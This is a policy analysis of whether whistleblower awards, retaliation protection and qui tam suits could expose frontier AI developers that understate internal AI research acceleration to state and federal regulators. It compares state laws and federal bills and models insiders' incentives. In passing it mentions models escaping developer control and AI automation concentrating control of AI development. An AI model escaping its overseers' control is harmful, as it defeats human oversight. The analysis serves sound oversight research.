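# Whistleblower awards and qui tam suits as a check on AI developers' reports

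## What AI developers must report and why a paid tip might matter

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Governments have begun to require these "frontier developers" to report on the risks of their own models, much as taxpayers report their own income. The developer runs the assessments, decides what they show and writes the summary. The records that could contradict the summary, such as experiment logs, internal studies and messages between researchers, stay inside the company, so an official who reads the report has to rely mostly on the developer's word.

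It is especially hard for outsiders to check a developer's *internal AI acceleration*, which is how much faster its own AI research goes because AI systems do part of the work. If a project that would take a team twelve months without AI takes four months with it, the acceleration is threefold. This acceleration affects how soon much stronger systems will arrive and how long everyone else has to prepare. A developer makes an *understatement* when it reports less acceleration than its own evidence shows, for instance by telling a regulator that AI tools bring "a modest gain" when an internal study found a threefold gain. An honest estimate that later proves too low is not an understatement, because the test is the evidence the developer had at the time.

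*Insiders* are the employees, contractors and former employees who have seen evidence that a report is false. An insider who takes that evidence to an authority, the public or a superior becomes a *whistleblower*. The law can support whistleblowers in two ways. *Employee protection* forbids or remedies retaliation but pays nothing for the information. For example, a researcher who is fired for writing to the attorney general can sue for her job and lost wages. An *award* is money that a government pays the whistleblower, usually as a share of what it collects from the wrongdoer. If an agency collects a $10 million fine and the award rate is 20 percent, the whistleblower receives $2 million.

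A *qui tam suit* goes further by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf without waiting for an agency to act. She keeps part of any money recovered. For example, a nurse can bring one if she knows that her hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, for operations that nobody performed.

The argument for paying whistleblowers rests on *detection odds*, the probability that someone able to act on a false report discovers that it is false. Suppose a developer expects to gain *G* from an understatement, faces a sanction *S* if caught, and estimates the detection odds as *p*. In purely financial terms, the understatement pays whenever *G* is larger than *p* × *S*. With a $1 million fine and odds of one in ten, the expected cost is $100,000. Odds of one in two would raise it to $500,000, which is still little to a company with revenue in the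 hundreds of millions. Awards are a way to raise *p*, but they don't change *S*, and because an award is normally a share of the sanction, a low *S* also limits how much a whistleblower can expect to receive.

### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, contains the reporting duty that comes closest to covering internal AI acceleration. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, places the heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, such a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of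 catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models.

Everything then depends on what counts as catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
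- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or the user

The list does not include faster research, so a developer whose AI systems had tripled the pace of its research could send California a truthful summary without mentioning the speedup.

Reports can still cover the acceleration of AI research indirectly. An assessment of whether a model might escape control could discuss how much of the company's research the model does and how closely people check it. The developer's published safety framework, which SB 53 also requires, might set a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and the developer would then have to be truthful about how it applied that threshold. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk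 or its management, and forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. ("Materially" means, roughly, that the falsehood could matter to a decision by someone relying on it.) Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The ban isn't tied to one type of document, so it appears to cover the confidential quarterly summary as well as blog posts.

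But confidentiality lowers the odds of detection. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Outside researchers, who might notice that a summary clashes with a company's public claims, will never see the summaries. This confidentiality was chosen during drafting. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors.

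New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the three state laws' size thresholds as materially identical and their concept of catastrophic risk as consistent. All three therefore have much the same gap on research speed. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among the duties the state laws share, but no measure of research speed. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a steady rise in the pace of research is not an incident, so it triggers neither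 deadline.

Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must send a state agency a written summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, and from 2028 they must also undergo annual independent audits. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that the bill creates no private right of action, so an insider cannot sue a developer under that law over a false report, either for herself or on the state's behalf.

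### What the federal bills would change

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Large developers' frameworks would have to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would open a confidential channel for reports on that risk. Workers who suffer retaliation would get reinstatement and double back pay (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*), but the draft includes no whistleblower award.

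On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers would have to submit the internal-use reports in summary form to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every three months, unless a developer and the government agree on another schedule. As in the draft, developers would not have to report a figure for internal AI acceleration. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill's preemption clause targets.

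That substitution would narrow the rule against false statements. SB 53's ban applies to false statements in any document. The matching ban in both federal texts covers only knowing inaccuracies, and only in the public transparency report that accompanies a new model. The FRONTIER Act also prohibits falsehoods in the statement a large developer files to register with the government and in reports and opinions under its section on independent verification. None of these federal rules appears to cover the confidential summary of internal-use risk, where a developer is most likely to understate the risk. A government lawyer could still argue that a false summary fails the duty to file one, and a general criminal statute already punishes knowing and material lies to federal agencies.

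The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors are a stronger answer. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization, whose work would extend to internal use. The assessor would get "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. This could make detection more likely even without a whistleblower. But because access depends on requests, an assessor has to know which study to ask for, and an insider may be the only person who can reveal that it exists.

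None of this is law. The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced.

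None of the three state laws or the two House texts requires developers to report a figure for internal AI acceleration, and none provides for whistleblower awards.

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Where acceleration could come up | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
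| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Catastrophic-risk assessments | State attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | State attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety framework; confidential reports on internal use | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
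| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk; outside assessment | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's daily penalty may be less stringent than the state penalties, since the state laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day and a state might pursue several violations at once. But the federal penalty could be larger for a single false statement that stays uncorrected. If the statement stayed on a developer's website for ninety days, the developer could owe up to $90 million under either House text, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted one violation.

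### Why a developer might report too little, or too much

The most obvious reason for a developer to understate its figures is to avoid scrutiny. A high figure invites questions from agencies, legislators and journalists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a developer's work on a model, or its internal use of one, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer's report that its AI systems now did most of its research would be evidence for that finding. The penalty for breaking a suspension order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

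A developer may also want to hide a lead. If rivals learn that its research has tripled in speed, they also learn that its approach works and is worth copying. This motive probably explains silence better than it explains false statements, because developers can lawfully keep such a figure from competitors. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

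A post on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, observes that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives companies a legal reason to avoid the subject. This matters especially for acceleration, because where no law requires a figure, a developer can leave it out without saying anything false, and an insider who knows the real number has no false report to expose.

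Developers have the opposite incentive with investors. A company that wants a high valuation benefits if investors believe its AI systems are speeding up its own research, so it may exaggerate the effect. The same developer could then report a threefold acceleration to shareholders and a modest one to a state agency. An internal study that established the true figure would show which audience the company had misled, and that would determine which laws and whistleblower rewards applied. These incentives are reasons to expect false reports, but they are not evidence that any developer has filed one.

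The United States already pays for inside information about false filings in other fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, pays a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Original information means the whistleblower's own facts or analysis that the SEC did not already have. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally pays 15 to 30 percent of what it collects because of a tip when more than $2 million is in dispute. Under the False Claims Act, a private person called a relator can bring a qui tam suit against anyone who has cheated the federal government out of money, and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of what the suit recovers.

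## What insiders can see of understated AI acceleration

Paying for tips can help only if someone inside the developer has evidence that its report is false. A company can measure internal AI acceleration in several ways that give different numbers. An insider therefore has to know what each figure measures before she can tell whether the reported one is false.

Anthropic published its own figures for code and staff output in *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, used the code figure to estimate how much more each Anthropic researcher gets done. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data, to prepare the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

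| Measure | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by its AI model, Claude | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| Output with AI, as staff estimate it | 4 times (median of 130 people) | Anthropic |
| Output per researcher, inferred from code | 2.8 times in the simplest model; best guess 2.5 | Kwa |
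| Overall pace of research, inferred from code | 1.8 times in the simplest model | Kwa |
| Pace at which its models improve | About 2 times the earlier rate | METR |

### Why the figures differ

Counts of code measure quantity, not productivity, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa cites, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to speed, since engineers might spend nearly as long specifying and checking code as they once spent writing it.

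Kwa gets from code to research by treating a researcher's output as the product of two inputs, code and everything else (thinking, planning experiments, writing up). Suppose coding took a fraction *β* of working time before AI, and code output then rises by a factor *M* while everything else stays the same. Output per researcher rises by

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on how much the extra code is worth. If the new code is 1.8 times as wordy and AI helps more with unimportant code than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that useful code may have grown by a factor of only about 2.5, which gives 1.6 in the same formula. If AI also speeds up non-coding work by a factor of 1.3, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

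Staff surveys cover the whole job, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Kwa recounts a 2025 METR experiment in which developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a May review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

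The wording of a survey matters too, because the time AI saves can differ from the value it adds. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value AI added to their work, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If she would never have built it by hand, her research may have gained very little, even though she saved most of a week on that task.

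A controlled trial, in which a coin flip decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, should avoid these problems, but it now works badly for the people who use AI most. In February, METR (2026) judged that the estimate from its latest trial was probably a lower bound, because it was missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which reposts METR's summary, adds that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that time records were unreliable for people running several AI agents at once. An AI company could therefore cite such a trial as its most rigorous evidence and still report a figure that is far too low.

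Even a perfect measure of each researcher's speed wouldn't show how fast research is moving, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is the labor speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* applies a steeper discount, estimating that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labor and better algorithms are only part of the progress.

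METR based its November estimate on the performance of the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That estimate covers all causes of the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, which would put the part due to AI at around 1.7 or 1.8.

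Some of the evidence for that figure exists only inside the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding data from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump.

Developers also disagree about what to track. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply,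 gives the example of three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. A developer that accurately reported only its loss would have shown almost no progress across those three models.

### A developer that reports 1.3

Suppose a developer called Larkfield tells California, in its confidential quarterly summary, that AI speeds up its research by a factor of 1.3. No law required Larkfield to include a figure. An internal study puts the speedup at 2.5. Work that would take a year without AI takes about nine months at 1.3 and less than five at 2.5.

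The report and the study could both be right, so their two numbers don't prove that Larkfield lied. If the study measured only how fast engineers work, an engineering speedup of 2.5 would translate into an overall speedup of about 1.3 to 1.4, assuming the same proportions (on a logarithmic scale) as in *My picture of the present in AI*. To prove a lie, an insider needs records that show what each number means and what Larkfield's managers believed.

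Developers probably keep many such records already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Several rely on data that companies collect for other reasons, such as computing budgets, headcount and research spending. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw Anthropic's computing use by type of training, scores for internal models, analyses of the AI speedup and forecasts for a future model. The last column of the table below is a guess at how a typical developer would share its records.

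| Record | What it could show at Larkfield | Who probably sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage dashboards | How much code and how many experiments AI agents handle | Most technical staff |
| Internal study | What the 2.5 measures and how firm it is | Its authors, research managers |
| Board papers | The speedup that executives reported to directors | Executives, directors, a few finance and legal staff |
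| Compute allocation | How much computing power goes to AI agents doing research | Infrastructure, finance and research leads |
| Hiring plans | Whether managers expect AI to do the work of planned hires | Recruiters, finance staff, team leads |
| Drafts of the report | Who changed the figure, and the reasons they gave | Policy, safety and legal staff |

Compute allocation and hiring plans are weak evidence by themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that headcount can stay high or even grow while AI takes over most tasks, as long as people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Customer demand or more efficient software can also change the share of computing power that goes to internal AI agents. These records are most useful for checking whether the company planned its spending around the number it reported.

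### A suppressed number

In the simplest case, Larkfield's study measured the overall pace of research, its managers accepted the result of 2.5, and someone changed it to 1.3 before the report went out. The study and the report together show the mismatch, and the drafts show how it came about. Board papers may be even more damaging. If Larkfield told its directors 2.5 in the same month that it told California 1.3, it can't easily argue that it distrusted its own study. A schedule for the next model that only works at 2.5 would also suggest that Larkfield believed the higher figure.

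Perhaps thirty people have read the study, including its authors, research managers and some executives. A handful of policy and legal staff wrote the report to California, and most of the study's readers have no reason to see it. So an engineer can know that research has more than doubled in speed without knowing that her employer told the state something else.

### A definition chosen for its low result

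Larkfield could also report a speedup of 1.3 without inventing a number. Suppose AI made its research 1.9 times as fast last year as it would have been without AI, and 2.5 times as fast this year. Measured against last year, the speedup is 2.5 divided by 1.9, or about 1.3. If Larkfield writes "AI has made our research 1.3 times as fast" and leaves out the baseline, almost any reader will assume the comparison is with no AI.

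Real baselines also vary, though each can be sensible for its purpose. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already doing some of the coding. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold relative to the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

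To prove that Larkfield chose its baseline to mislead, an insider would need to show what people knew when they chose it. The best evidence would be a memo listing the result under each definition, followed by a message in which someone picked the lowest because it would attract the least attention. A change of definition since the previous report would be weaker evidence. Perhaps five people would have seen the whole exchange: an analyst or two, the head of policy, a lawyer and an executive.

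A law could make acceleration harder to understate by fixing its definition in advance. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem with limits on computing power. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. Without a fixed definition, whether a report is misleading depends largely on whether it disclosed the definition it used. California's ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, but a figure would be hard to call misleading if the report plainly stated the baseline beside it.

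### An honest disagreement

Larkfield's managers may have read the study and sincerely thought it was wrong, perhaps because it counted code nobody needed or relied too heavily on a survey. A report of 1.3 would then not be an understatement. Kwa and Rush, who work at the same organization, disagreed about how much the same public figure proved.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*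 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so this looks much more like a judgment about wording than a suppressed number. But only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to 2.

If Larkfield's managers honestly disagreed with the study, there should be records of it. A memo written before the report would explain why they preferred 1.3, and the board papers and the plans for computing and hiring would use the same figure. The managers and reviewers who argued about the study would know this, but an engineer who had seen only the study would not, and she could report her employer in good faith and be wrong.

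### How many people could report it

The number of insiders matters because it takes only one to expose a false report. Suppose *n* people have the evidence and each reports it with probability *p*, independently of the others. (Here *p* belongs to one person. The formula below gives the detection odds.) Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one reports is

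1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Insiders with the evidence | Chance that each one reports | Detection odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% |

Awards and protection from retaliation are both meant to raise *p*, the chance that any one person reports. In a group of thirty, even a small rise makes a large difference. If each of the thirty has a 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 60 percent. In a group of five, each person would need a 17 percent chance to match that.

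Keeping the reported figure secret therefore lowers the chance of detection. If only five people at Larkfield know both numbers and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of detection is about 5 percent. Tripling each person's chance raises it to 14 percent. Letting all thirty readers of the study see what Larkfield told California would raise it to 26 percent, even if each person's chance of reporting stayed at 1 percent.

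The formula also assumes that every report reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. If the authority dismisses half of the reports, the 60 percent in the table falls to 36 percent. Such dismissals are a real danger here because 1.3 and 2.5 can both be honest answers.

The assumption that insiders act independently is more doubtful, since Larkfield's staff share managers, lawyers and friends. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a legal warning silences all thirty, and otherwise each has a 6 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 3 percent, but the chance of detection drops from 60 to 42 percent. People may also stay quiet because they expect a colleague to speak. If that cuts each person's chance of reporting in proportion to the size of the group, detection is no more likely with thirty insiders at 1 percent each than with five at 6 percent.

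Differences between people, by contrast, raise the odds of detection. If twenty-nine of the thirty would never report and the last has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the average chance is still 3 percent, but the odds of detection are 90 percent. A developer may have more to fear from one determined former employee than from a department of mildly uneasy ones. Once somebody has reported, colleagues may find it easier to confirm the story, which makes an authority more likely to believe it.

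### Fewer human witnesses

Fewer people may know about internal AI acceleration as it grows. Chan and colleagues cite *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, for the argument that automation could put control of AI development into fewer hands, because a developer would need fewer human researchers. That would also leave fewer witnesses. If AI agents run the experiments, analyze the results and draft the internal study, Larkfield's thirty readers might become five. At a 3 percent chance each, the chance of detection would fall from 60 to 14 percent, just when an understatement was hiding the most.

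Letting staff see only what their own work requires could have the same effect without any automation. Developers have a commercial reason to do this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company said the aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A company worried about rivals has similar reason to limit who sees a speedup study internally. The few who see it are easier to identify if it leaks, which may make them less willing to report.

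Anthropic's figures suggest this hasn't gone very far yet. The company could still poll 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and METR interviewed about fifteen staff members that autumn. Many employees experience the speedup every day, even if few see an official estimate of it. AI agents also leave detailed logs, which Chan and colleagues think could make their work easier to audit than human work, but someone has to know what to ask for, as with the records open to the FRONTIER Act's assessors.

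Outside evaluators could replace some of the missing witnesses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's assessment shows the limits of such arrangements. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Under its agreement with the company, METR could tell the public that its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, but not publish that evidence.

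## Why insiders speak or stay silent, with protection and with pay

The detection odds above rest on an assumed chance that each insider reports. That chance depends on what she stands to gain and lose. In a simple model, an insider who has evidence that Larkfield's report is false will take it to an authority if

*q* × *s* × *F* × *d* + *M* > *r* × *L*

The left side is what the insider expects to gain by reporting, in money and peace of mind, and the right side is what she expects to lose.

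| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that her tip ends in a sanction the government collects | 0.1 |
| *s* | Share of the sanction she receives as an award | 0.3 |
| *F* | Size of the sanction (*S* in the developer's own calculation earlier) | To be found |
| *d* | Discount for delay | 0.7 |
| *M* | Moral motive: the most she would pay to see the report corrected | $0 |
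| *r* | Chance that her employer retaliates | 0.6 |
| *L* | Her loss if it does | $5 million |

These values are assumptions, but each has a basis. A share of 0.3 is the top of the SEC's award range, and 0.7 is roughly the present value of $1 paid in five years, discounted at 7 percent a year. A loss of $5 million is about nine years' pay for an Anthropic engineer, based on the median of $557,000 that *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) takes from self-reported data.

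With these numbers, each dollar of sanction is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 2.1 cents, to the insider. Her expected loss is 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million. She will speak for money alone only if *F* exceeds $3 million divided by 0.021, which is about $143 million. If employee protection halves her expected loss, the threshold drops to about $71 million.

Protection lowers the right side of the inequality, either by deterring retaliation (a smaller *r*) or by compensating the insider for it (a smaller *L*). It works even if the government collects nothing. An award raises the left side, but only in proportion to the sanction. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30 percent award would be worth $21,000 to her in expectation, while protection that halved her expected loss would be worth $1.5 million.

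Under either House text, a developer could owe $90 million for ninety days of a false public statement. If the law paid awards on that sum, the insider's expected award would be $1.89 million. That is less than her $3 million expected loss, so she would not speak for the award alone. She would speak if protection also cut her expected loss to $1.5 million.

The answer is sensitive to every term:

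| Change from the values above | Sanction needed |
|---|---|
| None | $143 million |
| Award share of 10% instead of 30% | $429 million |
| Loss of $20 million instead of $5 million | $571 million |
| Chance of retaliation of 25% instead of 60% | $60 million |
| Chance of a collected sanction of 30% instead of 10% | $48 million |
| Moral motive worth $2 million instead of nothing | $48 million |

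The model probably makes reporting look easier than it is, because it treats a small chance of a fortune as equal to a certain payment of the same average value, and most people with a mortgage would prefer the certain payment. It also leaves out that an insider who helped write the false summary might report it for fear that a colleague will do so first.

### What thirty well-known cases show

Evidence on the real values is thin. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to supply some by studying whistleblowers outside AI. They drew thirty cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover fifteen industries, and 73 percent took place in the United States. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours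 on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the wrongdoing.

The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his forties who was doing well in a large organization. At least 90 percent were insiders. Half reported first to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. In the table below, the low end of each range counts unclear cases as a no, and the high end counts them as a yes.

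| What the thirty cases involved | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 33–63% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the tip | 40–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Unjust termination | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |

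The value of 0.6 for *r* is based on the retaliation rate, which fits the model imperfectly because it includes harassment. An insider would lose $5 million only if she lost her job, and probably her shares too. If only the 20 to 30 percent who unjustly lost their jobs suffered a loss that large, *r* should be about 0.25, and the sanction needed would fall to $60 million.

The sampling matters even more. Beri and Baker point out that their lists contain only people whose tips succeeded and favor famous cases. Only four of the thirty sought anonymity, and an employer can easily punish someone whose name is in the newspapers. A confidential tip to an agency should carry less risk. But the lists also omit people whose employers silenced them before anyone outside heard the story, and those people may have been treated worse. It isn't clear which bias is larger, and with thirty cases even an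 unbiased sample would give only a rough figure.

The same selection makes the moral motives hard to interpret. Only four of the thirty used a legal channel that could have paid them. Without an award, the inequality reduces to *M* > *r* × *L*, so nearly everyone who reports will have a strong moral motive. The people whom money might have persuaded stayed silent, so the sample leaves them out. The 87 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what an award would do.

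A study of people who could expect payment is more informative. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who had brought qui tam suits. The whistleblowers' leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of any recovery. Half of them reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. *L* should include this harm, which no court can fully compensate.

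Beri and Baker conclude with ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, most of which would change a term in the inequality. To raise the expected award, they want awards to be a large share of the sanction, and sanctions to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. For AI, they would set the share above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent unless sanctions were already big enough, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. The award should always stay below the sanction, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

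To reduce retaliation, they recommend banning it by law, allowing anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, keeping strong cybersecurity at the office, and offering witness protection to people threatened with violence. Having enough staff to process tips properly would raise *q*. The remaining recommendations are to publicize the program, build trust in it and advise people who aren't sure they have seen a violation. Advice would especially help a Larkfield engineer who had seen the study but not the report.

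### What the law already protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates.

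*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three whistleblower specialists, criticizes SB 53 for protecting a safety warning only if the danger reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. The threshold matters less when a developer's report is false. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation, so an insider who reports one doesn't have to show that anybody might die.

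The limit on who qualifies is more serious. Larkfield's safety staff would probably qualify, but a research engineer who had read the speedup study might not, and contractors don't. The engineer could instead use California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a superior. But she would have to reasonably believe that Larkfield had broken a law, which would be hard if no law required the company to report its acceleration.

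No federal whistleblower statute is written specifically for AI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would be the first. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Its definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill would protect them for reporting violations of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor with power to act.

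The bill offers no award for reporting, but an employee who proved retaliation would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would need to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The bill would also prevent employers from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

In June 2026, the bill was still in the Senate committee that had received it thirteen months earlier, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defense bill was still pending on December 8, 2026, the date of the House text in U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for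 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so the amendment had not become law by then. Congress can drop amendments before the final version.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act offers the same main remedies. The FRONTIER Act could instead leave insiders with less protection than they have now if courts decide that its override of state AI laws covers SB 53's employee protections.

### Where protection falls short

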